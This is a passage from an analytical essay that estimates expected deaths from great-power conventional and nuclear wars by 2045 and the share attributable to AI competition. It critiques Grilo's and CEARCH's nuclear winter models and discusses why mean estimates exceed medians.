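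The soot figure also affects the probability of a large war. Grilo expects no climate famine below 11.3 Tg of soot, which takes 1,070 detonations by his figures, so he defined a large war as one with at least that many. If the Los Alamos figure is right, the threshold rises to about 8,800 detonations, nearly every warhead he expects to exist, and the expected famine toll is close to zero. With the higher figure, the threshold falls to about 130, and his curve gives a 12% chance of such a war instead of 3.3%. Grilo kept the 3.3% when he tested the two views, so he understated the difference between them.

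He based the death rate on the scenario in which countries stop trading food, people eat all the grain now fed to animals, and households waste nothing. To account for trade, he divided the share of people with enough food by 94.8%, the share that normal harvests could support without trade. David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, objected that the 94.8% was calculated with today's levels of animal feed and household waste. With 5 Tg of soot, the same method would give a negative number of deaths.

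Denkenberger also expected failed harvests to stop much of the food trade on their own. Grilo calculated that if the cooling ended all of it, the death rate would be 9.4%, about twice his estimate. He later thought his estimate might instead be too high, because Xia and colleagues had found that ideal sharing and use of food could feed everyone even with 47 Tg of soot. These objections could double the estimate or cut it to a small fraction, but the choice between the two soot figures could change it far more.

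Grilo's upper bound contains an error. He gives a 95th percentile of 30.9 million famine deaths a year, or 803 million over the 26 years. But he counts climate famine deaths only if a large war happens, and there is a 96.7% chance that none does, so the 95th percentile should be zero. He reached 803 million by applying the range of death rates for a large war to every future with at least one detonation, though a detonation is about ten times as likely as a large war. Under his distributions, the 99th percentile is about 440 million deaths over the whole period.

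He also guesses that the explosions in a large war would kill 337 million people, slightly fewer than the famine would. He got this number by treating all 395 megatons as if they fell on cities. Only about 85 megatons do in his scenario, and applying the same method to those gives about 180 million deaths.

Other assumptions lead to far higher totals. Grilo calculates that Luisa Rodriguez's results imply 630 million expected deaths before 2050 from wars between the United States and Russia, almost 50 times his own figure. She applied her model, which has a median death rate of 78% from famine, to any war with at least one detonation in either country. A war that stopped after one or two detonations could not cause a famine nearly that severe, so 630 million is much too high even if the research on nuclear winter is correct.

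### CEARCH's estimate

A year later, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which compares causes for donors, came to a less alarming view of nuclear winter. Its *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* estimates the chance of a sudden cooling of at least 1°C over land at about 1 in 400 a year, mainly from volcanoes. It estimates the chance of a war with at least 100 nuclear detonations involving the United States, Russia or China at about 1 in 1,000 a year.

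According to the model behind that report, described in *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, 20% of large nuclear wars would cool the land by at least 1°C and 1% by at least 4°C. Multiplying the probabilities gives about a 1 in 5,000 chance each year that nuclear war cools the land by at least 1°C, or roughly 8% of all coolings that large. Nuclear war could still account for much more than 8% of the deaths, because countries that had just fought each other would be less likely to cooperate on food.

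CEARCH's main result is that a $1 million campaign for better government plans would prevent 6,000 deaths in expectation. That figure measures the campaign's value, so it is not comparable with Grilo's figure of 496,000 deaths a year.

ALLFED made three main objections:

- CEARCH gave Metaculus only about 20% of the weight in its probability of war, although Metaculus forecasts a risk three times as high.
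- A government that fears losing its land-based missiles has a reason to fire them quickly, so a war with over 100 detonations would probably grow much larger.
- CEARCH divided the soot from the Los Alamos simulations by 30, although those simulations could not reproduce real firestorms.

A reply to *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* similarly argues that the model covers only the case in which firestorms are unlikely.

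The report's author answered the first objection by pointing out that many experts saw India and Pakistan as a main source of wars with over 100 detonations, and that the Metaculus forecast covers those wars too. He tested the other two by running the model again. In the original run, a quarter of the simulated wars cooled the land by more than 0.66°C. That threshold rose to 1.24°C when he counted only wars with over 1,000 detonations, and to 3°C when he assumed 10% to 100% of the soot that Toon and colleagues predict. Dividing the Los Alamos soot estimate by a large number is easier to defend than ALLFED suggests, because the Los Alamos simulations turned all the carbon in the burned fuel into soot. Denkenberger himself estimates that about 2% of the burned material becomes soot, which would justify dividing by 47.

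### One probability and one toll

Neither Grilo nor CEARCH estimates how many of the deaths come from competition over AI. The simplest way to estimate this is to multiply together the probability that a nuclear catastrophe happens by 2045, a single death toll, and AI's share. The inputs here are illustrative. The nuclear experts' median estimates are a 5% risk of a catastrophe and a 20% reduction in that risk if AI were limited in nuclear command systems, while the superforecasters' medians are 1% and 7%.

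| Death toll | 5% risk, 20% share | 1% risk, 7% share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 500,000 | 35,000 |
| 400 million | 4 million | 280,000 |
| 5 billion | 50 million | 3.5 million |

The highest result is over 1,400 times the lowest. The death toll accounts for a factor of 100, the risk for a factor of 5 and the share for a factor of about 3.

The bottom row is misleading because it multiplies the probability of many different wars by the toll of only the worst. Most of the 5% comes from wars that are not between great powers, and a war needs to kill only 10 million people to count. The figure of 5 billion deaths comes from a model in which 4,400 warheads strike cities in the United States, Russia, China and several other countries. If one in a hundred of these wars killed 5 billion people and the others killed 50 million each, the average toll would be about 100 million. With a 5% risk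 and a 20% share, AI would then account for about 1 million expected deaths instead of 50 million.

The 5% has the opposite problem for conventional wars, which it leaves out entirely.

### Seven scenarios

A better calculation uses a separate probability, death toll and share for each kind of great-power war. The figures below are illustrative but consistent with the forecasts and death tolls in earlier sections. The scenarios do not overlap, and "conventional" means neither side uses nuclear weapons.

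| War by 2045 | Probability | Deaths | AI's share | Expected deaths charged to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conventional war | 25% | 50,000 | 10% | 1,250 |
| Long conventional war | 3% | 10 million | 10% | 30,000 |
| A few nuclear strikes | 2% | 1 million | 15% | 3,000 |
| US-China nuclear war, most food trade continues | 0.5% | 75 million | 20% | 75,000 |
| US-China nuclear war, food trade collapses | 0.1% | 400 million | 20% | 80,000 |
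| Russia-NATO nuclear war, limited famine | 1% | 150 million | 10% | 150,000 |
| Russia-NATO nuclear war, worst famine | 0.05% | 5 billion | 10% | 250,000 |
| Total | 31.65% | | | about 590,000 |

The total probability of war is about 32%. This is between the probabilities implied by the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts of fighting before 2030, if the yearly risk stays the same until 2045. The last four rows add up to 1.65%, which is consistent with the experts' view that great-power wars would cause about a third of nuclear catastrophes. Williams and colleagues collected those forecasts in spring 2024, and more than two years have since passed without a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe were the same every year, that would lower the remaining risk by about an eighth.

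The ratio of one long conventional war to about eight short ones roughly matches Clauset's power law, which gives a war that has killed 15,000 soldiers a 9% chance of reaching 1.5 million battle deaths. Both US-China tolls include about 40 million direct deaths, but they assume different outcomes for food.

AI's share is highest for the United States and China because they are the main rivals in AI and could fight over Taiwan. For Russia and NATO, most of AI's effect would come through warning systems, cyberattacks and faster strikes. The 10% for conventional wars is a guess, since the survey covered only nuclear catastrophes.

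The expected death toll of all the wars together is 5.1 million, and AI accounts for about 12% of it, or 590,000 deaths. This is about a seventh of the 4 million in the middle row of the simple calculation, mainly because the probability now covers only wars between great powers.

Grilo's figures would give a higher total. His 12.9 million expected famine deaths before 2050 correspond to about 10.4 million by 2045. Any war with over 1,070 detonations would have to involve at least one great power, because no other state has nearly enough warheads. If competition over AI accounts for 10% of these deaths, it would cause about 1 million from famine alone. His total is higher mainly because his probability of a war with over 1,070 detonations is about 2.7% by 2045, compared with the table's 1.65% for all great-power nuclear catastrophes, including much smaller ones.

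### Which inputs matter most

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Expected deaths charged to AI |
|---|---|
| None | 590,000 |
| Nuclear catastrophes a fifth as likely, as the superforecasters think | 145,000 |
| Nuclear catastrophes twice as likely | 1.1 million |
| AI's share 5% in every war | 255,000 |
| AI's share 20% in every war | 1.0 million |
| Long conventional wars three times as likely | 650,000 |
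| Worst famine impossible | 347,000 |
| Worst famine in about half of Russia-NATO nuclear catastrophes | 2.8 million |

Of the inputs to this estimate, the probability of the worst famine can raise total expected deaths the most. At 0.05%, that famine, with 5 billion deaths, makes up about 1/600 of the total probability of war but 42% of the expected deaths attributed to AI.

The 0.05% is also one of the hardest numbers to justify. It is low because the famine would require far more attacks on cities than the National Academies expect in a large exchange. The United States and Russia have about 3,570 deployed warheads combined, fewer than the 4,400 in the model, so they would have to bring stored weapons into use or have help from other states. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament implied about a 1.3% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 800 million people by 2045. Someone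 who trusted that forecast would need a number much higher than 0.05%, even after excluding wars that involve no great power.

AI's share is the only input that could make the result negative. If its share were −10% in every scenario, meaning that AI prevented more war deaths than it caused, expected deaths would be about 510,000 lower with AI than without it. Conventional wars are by far the most likely but hardly affect the total. Making the long ones three times as likely adds only 60,000 expected deaths.

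### Why the mean is so far above the median

Across the seven scenarios, the probability of no great-power war by 2045 is 68%, so the median death toll is zero. The mean, before applying AI's share, is 5.1 million. The 95th percentile is 1 million, because tolls of 10 million or more have a combined probability of 4.65%. A 90% range of zero to 1 million would therefore leave out nearly all the expected deaths. If a war happens, the median toll is 50,000 and the mean is about 16 million.

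Other estimates in this field are skewed in the same way. Given at least one nuclear attack, Grilo's curve has a median of 35 detonations and a mean of 342. CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* estimated that a trial of an emergency food source would, on average, do 14 times as much good per dollar as a leading charity, but gave it a 53% chance of doing less than the charity. A few very valuable outcomes raised the average.

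Multiplying medians hides such outcomes. Suppose each of these inputs has three equally likely values:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of war | 1% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Deaths | 20 million | 100 million | 2 billion | 707 million |
| AI's share | 2% | 10% | 30% | 14% |

Multiplying the medians gives 400,000 expected deaths (0.04 × 100 million × 0.10). If the inputs are independent, the correct answer is the product of their means, about 4.9 million. If they rise and fall together, so that all three are low, middling or high at once, the correct answer is about 20 million. They could well move together, because hostile governments may be more likely to fight, to attack cities and to race for AI.

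Grilo understood this problem and used means for most of his inputs, but the geometric mean he chose for soot behaves like a median. If the Los Alamos figure and the one based on Toon and colleagues are equally likely to be right, the expected soot is their ordinary average, which is 4.2 times their geometric mean. With the rest of his method unchanged, expected famine deaths before 2050 rise from 12.9 million to about 54 million. He defended his choice by pointing out that a smooth curve fitted through the two figures can have such a long upper tail that its mean far exceeds both. That is a good objection to using the curve, but it doesn't apply to the ordinary average, which always lies between the two figures.

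The same dispute arises over probabilities. A commenter on the *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* objected to using the arithmetic mean of three estimates of the chance of nuclear winter. If one person says 10% and another says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.05%. Lowering the second estimate tenfold, to 0.01%, leaves that mean at about 5% but cuts the geometric mean of the odds from about 1% to 0.3%. Using the geometric mean for the report's three estimates cuts the probability to 18% of its original value, and the trial's advantage over the charity from 14 times to 2.5 times.

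The right average depends on why the forecasters disagree. If each has seen a different part of the evidence, the geometric method may combine it better. If they have all seen the same evidence and one of them is right, the ordinary average gives the expected number of deaths.

Statistics from the survey by Williams and colleagues limit how high or low its mean forecasts could be. A mean cannot differ from the median by more than one standard deviation, which was 18.4 percentage points for the experts. Their mean forecast of nuclear catastrophe is therefore at most 23.4%, and the quartiles imply that it is at least about 6%. Scaling the four nuclear catastrophes in the table to this range gives about 700,000 to 2.6 million expected deaths attributed to AI. For the superforecasters, the mean is between 0.9% and 6.3%, giving about 130,000 to 730,000 expected deaths.
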